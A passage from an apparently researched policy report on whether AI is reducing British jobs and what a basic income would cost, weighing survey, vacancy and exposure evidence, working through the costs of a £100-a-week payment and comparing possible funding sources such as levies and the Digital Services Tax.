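| Sharing ownership | Public AI fund | Citizens get a dividend or other public benefit | When the investments pay | Investment returns, once the state has acquired the stakes |

UBI is mainly a form of insurance, although it pays people before they lose anything. Santens also calls it a dividend. One of his funding proposals would make large companies issue new shares to a national wealth fund each year, which would bring his plan close to Altman's.

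A government could combine several of these policies, but some would work against each other. An automation tax, for example, reduces the use of AI, and a public fund earns less when companies use less of it. One American proposal, which Semafor published, includes both, paying an "AI Dividend" from government stakes in AI companies and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The payments would start automatically when the economy met set conditions, so the money could arrive when jobs were disappearing. But a token tax falls on all AI use, so a hospital whose nurses used AI to write up their notes would pay it even if it had cut no jobs.

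## Whether AI is reducing jobs in Britain

How urgently Britain needs a basic income or an alternative depends partly on whether AI is already putting people out of work. On the evidence up to November 2026, AI has probably slowed hiring for some junior office work, but nobody has established whether it has reduced the total number of jobs in Britain.

Some researchers measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. This shows where AI might change work, but not whether any employer has bought it. Others survey employers, who know what software they have bought and what kinds of workers they have stopped hiring. But an employer who says AI removed ten jobs is partly guessing, because they can't know how many people the firm would have employed without it.

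The remaining approach is to compare vacancies or employment in jobs exposed to AI with those in jobs that AI hardly affects. Suppose adverts for bookkeepers fell by 30 per cent over three years and adverts for plumbers fell by 20 per cent. Something other than AI probably explains the 20 per cent fall that they share, and AI may explain the other 10 percentage points. But this comparison is valid only if adverts for both jobs would have fallen by the same percentage without AI, and a rise in interest rates, for example, might affect demand for bookkeepers and plumbers differently.

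### Morgan Stanley's 8 per cent

In the week of Stockwood's interview, Bloomberg reported a Morgan Stanley survey in which British companies said AI had led to net job losses of 8 per cent over the previous 12 months. That was the highest figure in the five countries surveyed and twice the average, according to Bloomberg's report in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine. Net job losses are the jobs that companies cut or left unfilled because of AI, minus the new ones they hired for. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* gave the two figures separately for each country.

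| Country | Jobs cut or left unfilled | New hires | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% |

British companies shed about the same share of jobs as German and Australian ones. Their net figure was worse because they hired fewer people.

*AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), Morgan Stanley's summary of its survey, reports a sample of 935 executives in five countries. If the bank divided them evenly between the countries, about 187 were British. All the executives' companies had used AI for at least a year and were in one of five industries: retail and distribution of everyday goods, property, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. The survey covered no banks, law firms or software companies.

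The 8 per cent is therefore a share of the jobs at companies like these, not of all British jobs. If a country had 1,000 jobs, and 100 of them were in the five industries, at companies that had used AI for a year, an 8 per cent net loss at those companies would be eight jobs, or 0.8 per cent of the country's total. The survey doesn't cover the other 900 jobs. If a rival company without AI hired three of the people who lost their jobs, the country would have lost only five jobs.

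Official figures also show a fall in jobs across Britain much smaller than 8 per cent. The country has roughly 30 million employees on company payrolls, so an 8 per cent loss would be about 2.4 million jobs in a year. In April 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that the number of employees on payrolls had fallen by 74,000 over the year from all causes, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock as UK Job Losses*.

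Even for the companies surveyed, the figure is uncertain because the average depends heavily on how much weight each size of company gets, and Morgan Stanley's summary does not explain the weighting. Across the five countries, companies with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net job loss of 15 per cent, while those with fewer than 49 reported a net gain of 4 per cent. Stephen Byrd, the bank's head of sustainability research, said the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario for workforce impact", but he also considered them an early warning.

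Executives may also be blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway as part of ordinary restructuring, which was the view of Oxford Economics, a consultancy quoted by ITPro. Rebecca Hinds of the software company Glean complained that British boards cut staff before measuring AI's benefits. If she is right, managers' belief in AI did cause those job losses, but the companies may have to hire again if the software does less than they expected.

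The American result is a reason to doubt that AI alone explains the British one. Companies in both countries reported almost identical productivity gains of about 11.5 per cent, yet the American companies added jobs. A company that can sell more can use the staff time that AI saves, but if its sales are flat and its payroll costs are rising, it has a reason to cut jobs.

Morgan Stanley's second survey, from spring 2026, covered banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. British companies reported a net loss of 6 per cent, against an average of 5 per cent, while German companies reported a net gain of 1 per cent. The British result is less likely to be a quirk of the first sample now that it has been repeated in different industries, but the method has the same weaknesses.

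Surveys that aren't limited to established users of AI find much less effect on jobs. In the survey Curtice described in February, more than 80 per cent of firms in several countries reported no effect on employment. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 per cent of respondents to the company's global survey in 2025 expected AI to reduce their headcount. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had, but 39 per cent expected cuts over the next year. The cuts may be taking longer than managers expected, but so far their forecasts have been poor evidence of what they would do.

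An MP asked whether the government would reconsider its AI plan because of the 8 per cent figure. In a written reply on 6 February, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Narayan began by saying that the government "notes" the research.

### London, finance and exposure

Khan warned of a possible "new era of mass unemployment", and Kendall warned of trouble for entry-level jobs in finance and law. Three months later, the Greater London Authority, which Khan heads, published a study that tests part of what they said.

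Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, used a method from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The ILO's researchers asked workers and experts how far generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could automate a selection of about 30,000 work tasks. Two language models then scored the remaining tasks, using the human ratings as a guide. The exposure levels range from Level 1, for occupations in which AI could do only a few tasks, to Level 4, for those in which it could do most tasks, with little variation between them.

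The study classed at least 46 per cent of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, as exposed at one of the four levels, compared with 38 per cent for the whole country. About 313,000 Londoners were at Level 4, most of them in administrative jobs, and another 748,000 were at Level 3, which includes accountants and software developers. In finance and insurance, 77 per cent of workers were exposed and 46 per cent were at the top two levels. In information and communication, 77 per cent of workers were also exposed, but fewer people were at the top two levels.

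So London and its finance industry are more exposed than most of Britain. The study gives less support to Kendall's worry about law, because it puts legal associate professionals, the group that includes paralegals, at Level 1. That rating may be due more to the method than to what is happening in law firms, since the method scores a fixed list of tasks for each occupation and can't distinguish a trainee's work from a senior colleague's.

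Exposure figures also vary widely with the method used. The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published on 28 January 2026, used an estimate from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that about 70 per cent of British workers are in exposed occupations. The London study's figure for Britain is 38 per cent. The IMF compares what AI can do with the human abilities that each occupation needs, while the ILO scores tasks. The IMF also judges that AI is more likely to help than to replace about half of the workers it counts as exposed. Commentators can therefore cite figures ranging from 70 per cent down to 6 per cent, the share of Londoners at Level 4, but neither is a forecast of job losses.

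Reported job losses don't follow exposure to AI very closely, either. Transport has relatively low exposure in the London study, but Morgan Stanley's first survey, which included transport and retail, found a larger net job loss in Britain than its second, which included banking and software. The surveys took place at different times, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company's sales and costs may matter as much as the number of tasks AI can do.

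Khan was more measured in his foreword to the study than in January. "High exposure does not automatically mean job losses", he wrote, adding that London should be ready to respond quickly where the threat to jobs was real. This is consistent with his January warning, which was about what could happen. He also set up a London AI and Jobs Taskforce of employers, workers' representatives and researchers. Dwan-O'Reilly found little evidence that firms using AI had changed their headcount. Early signs of slower recruitment in the most exposed administrative and professional jobs were inconclusive.

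### Fewer openings for beginners

The best British evidence that AI affects hiring comes from job adverts. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* that he compares both occupations and firms. In his December 2025 paper, he found that adverts fell by an extra 3.9 per cent in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI, roughly the gap between an average job and one in the top sixth. The effect became clear about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then grew. It appeared in highly paid occupations but not in low-paid ones.

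However, the January assessment says the adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, which would be mid-2024 if the count starts at ChatGPT's release. Vickers reported a 5.8 per cent fall in junior posts at exposed firms, apparently from the same research. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a firm can keep advertising while employing fewer juniors, for example by asking for more experience.

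*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) used the relationship between AI exposure and hiring before ChatGPT to predict later vacancies. In the second quarter of 2025, vacancies in exposed occupations were about 5.5 per cent below the prediction. Pay for exposed work had also weakened, and the paper took the two together as early evidence of displacement. The method allows for differences between occupations that predate ChatGPT, but it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that hit office work after 2022.

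McKinsey found that British job adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and by 21 per cent in those with low exposure. Bloomberg calculated in January 2026 that vacancies had fallen by 37 per cent since 2022 in jobs likely to be affected by AI, and by 26 per cent in other jobs. In both cases, vacancies for the less exposed jobs fell more than half as much as those for the exposed jobs. On Bloomberg's figures, only the 11-point difference could plausibly be due to AI.

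Five months later, Bloomberg's own economists cast doubt on even those. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports their finding that vacancies in roles exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT's release. Vacancies fell further just after the release but had risen since the summer of 2024, and several vulnerable sectors employed more private-sector workers than they had when ChatGPT was released. Anyone who starts the comparison in 2022 therefore attributes to AI part of a decline that had already begun.

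These results can be reconciled, because vacancies can rise and still be below the level that past patterns would predict, and both Klein Teeselink's study and Bloomberg's June analysis put the turning point around the middle of 2024. Together, the results suggest that AI reduced hiring in exposed occupations by a few per cent in 2023 and 2024, and that some of the loss may have lasted into 2025. A fall of a third or more is far too large to attribute to AI.

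Beginners seem to have done worse than average. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming in Britain fell by 44 per cent in 2024, though the UK Government warned against attributing that directly to AI. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in payroll records that employment fell by 13 per cent among people early in their careers in occupations highly exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones.

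Morgan Stanley's respondents agreed that junior staff were most at risk, but differed on how much experience those staff had. Across all countries in the first survey, companies most often cut the jobs of people with no previous experience. According to Carrier Management, British employers were most likely to cut jobs that required two to five years' experience. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in December 2025 that AI could disrupt the way workers move up into senior jobs.

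Redundancy figures will leave out most of any effect AI has on jobs, because they don't count people who were never hired. If a law firm takes on five trainees instead of ten, it makes nobody redundant, but five graduates who would have had a job are still looking for work.

### Payroll taxes, interest rates and weak demand

Britain's jobs market was weak in 2025 and 2026, and much of the weakness had little to do with AI. Vacancies fell by about half a million, or more than a third, between 2022 and January 2026, and sectors highly exposed to AI accounted for only a fifth of the fall. Hospitality, which has relatively low exposure, accounted for 53 per cent of job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

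The government raised employers' national insurance contributions, a payroll tax, in April 2025. It also raised the minimum wage substantially. Both changes make employing people more expensive, and a higher minimum wage most affects the low-paid jobs where many young people start. Firms in the Decision Maker Panel, a survey whose results the Bank of England publishes, were more likely to say they had cut staff because of the tax than because of the minimum wage. Firms that had not cut staff in response to the tax reported steady employment growth of about 2.1 per cent. This result is partly circular, since growing firms are unlikely to report cuts, but it shows that many British employers were still expanding.

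Youth unemployment reached 13.7 per cent in the three months to November 2025, the highest since 2020. The figure covers young people seeking all kinds of work, so it doesn't isolate the effects of AI, though people often cite it as a sign of them. AI might explain why a graduate can't find work at a bank that has stopped recruiting analysts, but it is very unlikely to explain why a would-be barista can't find work at a café that can't afford another wage.

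The effects of interest rates are harder to separate from those of AI because, as the Yale Budget Lab research centre pointed out, information, finance and professional services are sensitive to interest rates and also highly exposed to AI. American rates began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Britain's rates rose in the same period, which would fit Bloomberg's finding that vacancies in jobs exposed to AI were falling before ChatGPT. The Yale lab, which studied 33 months of American data, also found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions.

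The Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026) announced another rise in November, so if banks and consultancies hire fewer people in 2027, AI and higher interest rates will again both be possible explanations.

Higher taxes and AI can also cause job losses together. Suppose it costs £28,000 a year to employ a receptionist, and software that could do her work would cost £28,500, so her employer keeps her. A tax rise then adds £800 to the cost of employing her, and the employer buys the software. Without the tax rise she would still have her job, and without the software she probably would too. A mortgage broker told Bloomberg that rising staff costs were pushing smaller businesses towards AI and outsourcing in this way. Such job losses can't be attributed to the tax or the software alone, but a government that wanted to save the jobs could act on either.

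The Bank of England's most recent description of the jobs market doesn't identify a cause. In November 2026 Clare Lombardelli, one of its rate-setters, said the market was "stuck in low gear" as employers curbed recruitment (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*). She attributed the cooling to weak hiring rather than firing, and said young people made up about 40 per cent of the unemployed (Financial News, 2026, *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing*). Morgan Stanley's companies described the same pattern when they stopped replacing people who left, but it also occurs in an ordinary slowdown, because nervous employers freeze recruitment before they sack anybody.

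One Danish study avoids many of these difficulties because it measures the use of AI instead of exposure to it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used detailed records and found no measurable effect on workers' pay or hours, even among early adopters and people who used AI every day. Workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs much as before. The study provides better evidence about what AI causes than any of the British studies, but it covers a country with different employers and taxes, and an earlier generation of AI.

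### What ministers could claim

In the January assessment, officials reported that hiring had fallen faster in occupations exposed to AI, but they could not say that AI was the cause. They also cited other studies that found no significant effect on employment. In a written answer of 5 June, the business minister Kate Dearden said there was "limited conclusive evidence AI is reducing employment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, 2026).

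There was limited conclusive evidence either way on whether AI was reducing employment, because hardly anybody in Britain had the data to find out.

The AI Economics Institute (2026) began publishing in June and issued a prospectus on the 8th listing the questions it plans to study, including how AI affects workers and how well they move into new jobs. The prospectus contains no estimate of jobs lost or created, so neither ministers nor their critics can use it to show whether AI has caused a net job loss.

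Nearly six months later, the government was still describing plans to find out whether AI was reducing jobs. On 30 November the employment minister, Andrew Western, answered an MP's question about graduate and entry-level jobs by saying that officials were "actively monitoring" AI's impact. He said the Budget had given the institute another £23 million, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

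### What faster displacement would look like

All these findings describe AI that is now out of date. The dip in job adverts that Klein Teeselink found came in the first 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the London study was based on the abilities of models from early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that the best systems can finish about half the time. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Coding is one of the things AI does best, so an office manager's job has not changed as much. Still, a study that found little effect from the AI of 2023 is weak evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026.

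The office published its scenarios in June to help departments test their policies. It doesn't say how likely each scenario is, and it leaves out any action the British government might take.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Displacement stays within certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Displacement is considerable |
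| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt and many new roles appear |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Displacement is widespread |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Displacement is widespread |

AI is about equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but workers fare very differently. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, employers let AI handle most tasks without people, and the profits go largely overseas. Even an exact prediction of AI's capabilities in 2030 would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two Britain would get. A slowdown in AI progress would not necessarily protect jobs either, since in the Open Frontier scenario widespread use of fairly limited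 systems displaces many workers.

If AI began to displace workers quickly rather than slowly, the change would probably show up first in redundancies. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers might have 120 leave each year to retire or take other jobs. If AI removes the need for 100 handlers a year, the insurer can replace only 20 of the leavers and make nobody redundant, but the people it would otherwise have hired lose out. If AI removes the need for 400 a year, the insurer must make 280 people redundant even if it stops hiring.

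Britain in November 2026, with weak hiring and few sackings, looked more like the insurer in the slow case. Stockwood's "jobs that go immediately" would look like the fast case. Experienced staff would lose their jobs along with beginners, and they would take longer to find work because other insurers would be cutting jobs too. The Treasury would collect less tax on wages, and if the profits went abroad, as they do in Transformation Economy, it couldn't easily make up the loss by taxing companies.

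### The data that would settle it

Researchers lack data on which British employers use AI, when they started and what they use it for. Tax records already show how many people each employer pays. If researchers could link the two, they could compare firms that adopted AI in 2025 with similar firms in the same industry that adopted it later or not at all. Both groups would have faced the same interest rates and payroll taxes. If junior employment had followed the same trend in both groups before 2025, but the adopters then employed fewer juniors than the others, AI would be the most likely reason.

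Researchers would still have to check that the adopters weren't already planning job cuts, since a struggling firm might buy AI to help it cut staff. They would also need data from firms other than the large companies that have volunteered it to the institute. In the ONS survey that officials used for the January assessment, 36 per cent of businesses with at least 250 staff had adopted AI, compared with 14 per cent of those with five to nine. Morgan Stanley's results suggest that small firms may be adding jobs while larger ones cut them, so relying on data from large companies could make AI look worse for employment than it is.

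A separate project at the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, may improve the exposure measures. Its researchers have piloted an experiment in which a representative sample of British workers do standard job tasks under controlled conditions. This should show what AI can do in ordinary jobs better than asking experts to rate a list of tasks, though it won't show how employers respond.

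Comparing firms can't by itself show AI's total effect on jobs in Britain. An accountancy practice that uses AI and cuts ten jobs may charge its clients less, and the clients may spend the savings in ways that create work elsewhere, as Niemietz expects. The practice may also take business from a rival without AI, which then cuts jobs too, and a comparison of the two firms would make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. Researchers would also have to track how many people who lost a job found another, how long it took and what it paid. They would need to count the jobs AI has created as well, which officials listed in January among the things nobody in government could yet measure.

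## What a British basic income would cost and who would pay

The cost of a universal payment depends mainly on its size and on which benefits and tax allowances it replaces. Job losses from AI would hardly change the cost, because people who keep their jobs receive the payment too. A rough estimate is therefore possible now, even though nobody knows how many British jobs AI will remove.

### The sum for £100 a week

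Suppose the state paid every adult £100 a week, or £5,200 a year. That is slightly more than the basic Universal Credit allowance for a single person aged 25 or over, which is about £425 a month. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so the gross cost, the total paid out, would be £286 billion a year.

The payment could replace some of what the government already provides:

- About 13 million people receive a state pension. If the first £100 of their weekly pension became their basic income, they would get exactly what they get now, and the payment would add nothing to the bill for them. That takes off £68 billion. They would have to keep their tax-free allowance, or they would lose out.
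- Most people pay no income tax on their first £12,570, which saves a basic-rate taxpayer £2,514 a year. Ending that allowance for the 30 million or so taxpayers below pension age would bring in about £75 billion.
- About 8 million people claim Universal Credit. The new payment could replace their basic allowance and leave the extra help with rent, children and disability alone. If that cut the average claim by £4,000 a year, it would save £32 billion.

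That leaves a net cost of £111 billion a year. These are round numbers, and a proper model would use real household records, but better data would probably not change the scale. A strict UBI would also include children. Paying 14 million of them half the adult rate would add £36 billion to the gross cost, some of which the government could recover by ending Child Benefit.

Income tax (excluding self-assessment) and National Insurance together brought in about £480 billion in 2025-26, according to Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026). The government would need another £111 billion, almost a quarter as much again. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility's October forecast, *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), expected ministers to meet their main budget rule in 2029-30 with only £15 billion to spare. On the same day, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) ruled out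 "broad-based tax rises", the only kind that could raise £111 billion.

The net cost would also grow if the basic income rose with prices each year while the allowance it replaced would have stayed at £12,570, because the saving from ending the allowance would cover less and less of the bill. In November the chancellor, John Healey, defended keeping income tax thresholds frozen, as Law360's *Healey Defends Frozen Tax Thresholds, Backs Leak Inquiry* reported.

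### How it would affect three people

If income tax covered the whole £111 billion, the government would have to add about 9p in the pound to every rate. The basic rate would rise from 20 to 29 per cent and the higher rate, still starting at £50,270, from 40 to 49 per cent. The 30 million taxpayers below pension age have roughly £1.3 trillion of income between them, an average of about £43,000 each, so each extra penny in the pound would raise £13 billion once the tax-free allowance had gone.

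The table shows the yearly effect on someone with no earnings, someone on £39,000 (roughly the median for full-time work) and someone on £90,000. The person with no earnings appears twice because the effect depends heavily on whether they can claim Universal Credit.

| | Basic income | Extra income tax | Universal Credit lost | Overall change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No earnings, on Universal Credit | £5,200 | £0 | £5,100 | +£100 |
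| No earnings, not entitled to it | £5,200 | £0 | £0 | +£5,200 |
| Earns £39,000 | £5,200 | £6,024 | £0 | −£824 |
| Earns £90,000 | £5,200 | £10,614 | £0 | −£5,414 |

The worker on £39,000 adds £5,200 to the gross cost, but she pays back all of it plus another £824. The gross figure therefore overstates the burden, because much of the money goes to people who pay it back. Anyone below pension age who earned less than about £29,800 would be better off, unless a loss of Universal Credit cancelled the gain.

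Her tax rate still rises, though. Including National Insurance, she now keeps 72p of each extra pound she earns, and under the scheme she would keep 63p. The higher earner would keep 49p instead of 58p. If people's total earnings fell by 5 per cent in response, income tax would fall short by about £19 billion at the new basic rate alone, and rates would have to rise again.

The poorest person in the table, an unemployed man on Universal Credit, would gain only about £2 a week. He would also no longer have to prove that he was looking for work to receive his basic allowance, which he might value a great deal. The large gains would go to people whom means-testing now excludes. Raising the payment would help the poorest more, but every extra £10 a week would cost about £29 billion gross.

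### Where the £200 billion figure comes from

Press reports often say that the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, put the cost of a UBI at more than £200 billion a year. Nicholson used the same figure in City AM. The figure comes from the IFS's *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025), a short article written for Economic Review, a magazine for A-level students, and republished on the IFS website.

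The article multiplies the basic rate of Universal Credit, then about £400 a month, by the number of working-age adults, which its total implies is about 42 million. Nicholson described the total as the cost of paying every adult, but including pensioners would raise it to about £264 billion.

The figure of "over £200 billion" is correct, but it is a gross cost. The article says that much of the necessary tax rise would come from the people receiving the payment, so the figure alone overstates the burden. Paying for the scheme would still be difficult. The article argues that a large bill would remain even if the government scrapped all means-tested benefits, and that higher taxes would undo any improvement in the incentive to work.

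### Other British costings

The lowest prominent estimate comes from two supporters of basic income, Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*. They modelled payments of £8,040 a year for each adult and £4,020 for each child, which they describe as roughly the poverty level. Using 2019-20 data, they estimated the net cost at £45 billion, or 2 per cent of national output. Their adult payment is over 50 per cent more than £100 a week and their scheme also covers children, yet it apparently costs less than half as much.

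This is mostly because Widerquist and Arndt define the cost as only what people gain after paying tax on their other income. They apply a 50 per cent tax rate to the other income of those who gain. A woman earning £10,000 would receive £8,040 and pay £5,000 in tax, so she would add £3,040 to the cost. By this measure the worker on £39,000 in the earlier example adds nothing, because she pays more in tax than she receives.

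The £45 billion figure is a reasonable measure of how much money would move from richer people to poorer ones, but the government would have to collect far more than that in extra tax. The figure is low partly because people on modest wages would lose half of each pound they earned. Many Universal Credit claimants already lose 55p of each pound, but other low earners don't.

Smaller payments can cost less, however cost is defined. Luke Martinelli of the University of Bath simulated a series of schemes in *The Fiscal and Distributional Implications of Alternative Universal Basic Income Schemes* (2017). One paid everyone the value of the tax-free allowance and abolished both the allowance and Child Benefit. At today's allowance, the payment would be about £48 a week. According to the University of Bath's *Report details policy costs of implementing universal basic income*, the scheme would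 have cut child poverty by a third at a net cost of £36 billion. A basic-rate taxpayer would have gained nothing from exchanging the allowance for the payment. The money would have gone to people who earned too little to use the allowance, which explains both the cost and the effect on poverty.

Martinelli also tested an income for everyone aged 18 to 25, which would replace the main out-of-work benefits for that age group. It would have cost £23 billion and reduced poverty by around 10 per cent. This version deserves more attention if AI mainly harms people at the start of their careers, though it would not help workers over 25 who lose their jobs.

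Critics tend to cost payments much larger than £100 a week. Ryan Bourne, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, took the £19,200 a year proposed for the pilots in Jarrow and East Finchley and applied it to every adult. He estimated the cost at about £1 trillion gross and £600 billion net, even after abolishing working-age welfare, the state pension and the tax-free allowance. His arithmetic is correct, and it is a good objection to treating those pilots as trials of a national policy, but it is little help in estimating the cost of £100 a week.

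An article in AB magazine, a publication for accountants, assumed that half of British workers had lost their jobs to AI. It argued that £400 a month would then be too little, and estimated that paying £1,500 a month would cost £750 billion gross, or about £450 billion if it replaced all other welfare payments, including the state pension.

| Yearly payment | Who receives it | Gross cost | Net cost |
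|---|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the tax-free allowance in 2017 | Everyone | Not given | £36bn |
| £4,800 | Working-age adults | Over £200bn | Not given |
| £5,200 | All adults | £286bn | £111bn |
| £8,040, or £4,020 for a child | Everyone | About £500bn at today's population | £45bn, counting only net gains |
| £18,000 | Working-age adults | £750bn | £450bn |
| £19,200 | All adults | About £1tn | £600bn |

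UBI is also criticised as poor value for money. The Economics Observatory, a website on which academic economists explain research, cites a Scottish study by the Fraser of Allander Institute. The study estimated that lifting one child out of poverty would cost £293,000 a year through a UBI, against £10,000 through policies aimed at the poorest families. A universal payment is bound to do badly on this measure, since most of the money goes to adults who aren't poor, and reducing child poverty is only one of its purposes. Still, the gap is hard to dismiss, and a targeted benefit is the better choice for anyone whose main concern is poor children.

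### What a windfall levy could raise

Stockwood's suggestion was that technology companies should pay. A levy needs something to tax, and he never said what.

Profit is the obvious thing to tax, but a tax on British profits would probably miss most of the windfall from AI. The companies likely to make the most from AI "sit largely outside of our tax base", as Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) put it in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (2026). The tax would still reach their British offices, and British firms that use AI well.

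No official figure exists for AI profits arising in Britain, but we can estimate an upper limit. The government now expects AI to add £120 billion to the economy by 2030. It previously used a figure of £400 billion, which came from a report commissioned by Google, as Stan (2026) explained in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, on the technology site The Next Web. The reading most favourable to a levy is that the £120 billion is extra output every year. Some of that would go to wages. If a third became profit, and half of that profit was taxable in Britain, the levy would apply to £20 billion. A rate of 25 per cent, on top of ordinary corporation tax, would raise £5 billion.

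The two shares are guesses, and either could be badly wrong. But £5 billion would give each adult only about £1.75 a week. Even confiscating all £40 billion of profit would cover little more than a third of the net cost of a basic income of £100 a week.

Taxing sales to British customers avoids the problem of where a company records its profits. Britain already does this with the Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large technology companies make from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It applies to companies with worldwide revenue above £500 million, of which at least £25 million comes from British users. The tax raised £944 million in 2025-26, up from £808 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026).

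That is £17 a year for each adult, and less than a hundredth of the £111 billion. The tax rate is 2 per cent, so the yield implies about £47 billion of taxable revenue. Taking all of it would pay for less than half of the scheme. The OBR expects the tax to raise £1.4 billion by 2030-31, though the Treasury says it is temporary, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

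Extending the tax to AI subscriptions wouldn't add much at first. Powell put Anthropic's revenue at $30 billion. If 5 per cent of that came from Britain, a 2 per cent tax would collect $30 million. Revenue may grow very quickly, though, and a revenue tax collects money even from a company that has yet to make a profit.

In an August 2026 report for IPPR, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell called for an international tax on the tokens AI models produce "to directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models", according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026). The tax could work wherever a company recorded its profits, provided that governments agreed on which country could tax which tokens. The rate would be awkward to set because, as AI became cheaper, a fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price, while a percentage tax would raise less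 from each token.

Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* takes a more conventional approach, preferring higher VAT, corporation tax and capital gains tax to any special AI tax. These taxes already exist and have much larger bases than an AI tax would. VAT also reaches foreign suppliers, because it depends on where the customer is. The article argues that AI would lower firms' costs enough to offset the effect of the tax rises on prices. If it didn't, shoppers would pay more, including those who had just lost their jobs.

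Powell thinks the right tax depends on who gets the profits from AI. If a few AI developers keep them, governments should tax those companies specifically. If they spread to all firms that use AI, corporation tax should rise. She wants officials to prepare for both, which seems sensible because nobody knows which will happen. By mid-November the Treasury was reportedly examining an AI tax, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Tax* (2026), but no rate or design had emerged.

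One advantage of taxing land is that its owners can't move it abroad. The Adam Smith Institute estimates that an annual tax of 1 per cent on land values could pay each recipient £24 a week. That is roughly fourteen times what the illustrative AI levy would fund, but less than a quarter of £100.

### When jobs go, so does the tax

Income tax could pay for most of a basic income while most people were working. If they weren't, tax receipts would fall as welfare costs rose. International Business Times UK reported in September 2026 that Darren Jones had warned of this. In his lecture *A modern Britain* on 30 November, Jones (2026) cited estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, cost up to £50 billion in tax and add up to £20 billion to welfare spending. He noted that the two sums together are more than the defence budget.

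According to Policy in Practice, a company that provides benefits calculators, the Windfall Trust is a young organisation that prepares for extreme cases in which AI takes over a whole range of human tasks. The figures at the top of the trust's range should not be read as a forecast.

The figures are plausible for the number of people involved, however. If the £50 billion is the tax lost from the seven million workers, it comes to about £7,100 each. An employee on £39,000 and her employer together pay about £12,500 a year in income tax and National Insurance, so the estimate allows for many of the seven million finding other work or having earned less to begin with. It is doubtful whether AI will affect anything like seven million people.

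How much the Treasury recovers depends on where the savings go. Suppose an employer replaces that worker, who costs £44,100 a year including National Insurance, with software costing £14,100. If the firm keeps the £30,000 as profit, it pays £7,500 in corporation tax, and the Treasury recovers more than half of what it lost. If the software costs £40,000 because a foreign supplier has few competitors, the firm makes only £4,100 in extra profit and pays about £1,000 in extra tax. Jones's second worry is about this case, in which "wealth generated in Britain" would be "taxed in other countries".

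Britain may be more exposed than most countries because the sectors that bring in the most tax, finance and professional services, are also among those Powell considers most vulnerable to AI. City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* made the same point in April.

Faster growth could offset most of Jones's £70 billion. The OBR calculates that annual borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than forecast. But Britain taxes wages heavily, so a productivity gain that went to shareholders abroad would presumably help the public finances much less than one that raised British pay. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) rightly treats productivity, job displacement and the share of income going to capital as separate variables in its American scenarios,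 since any combination is possible.

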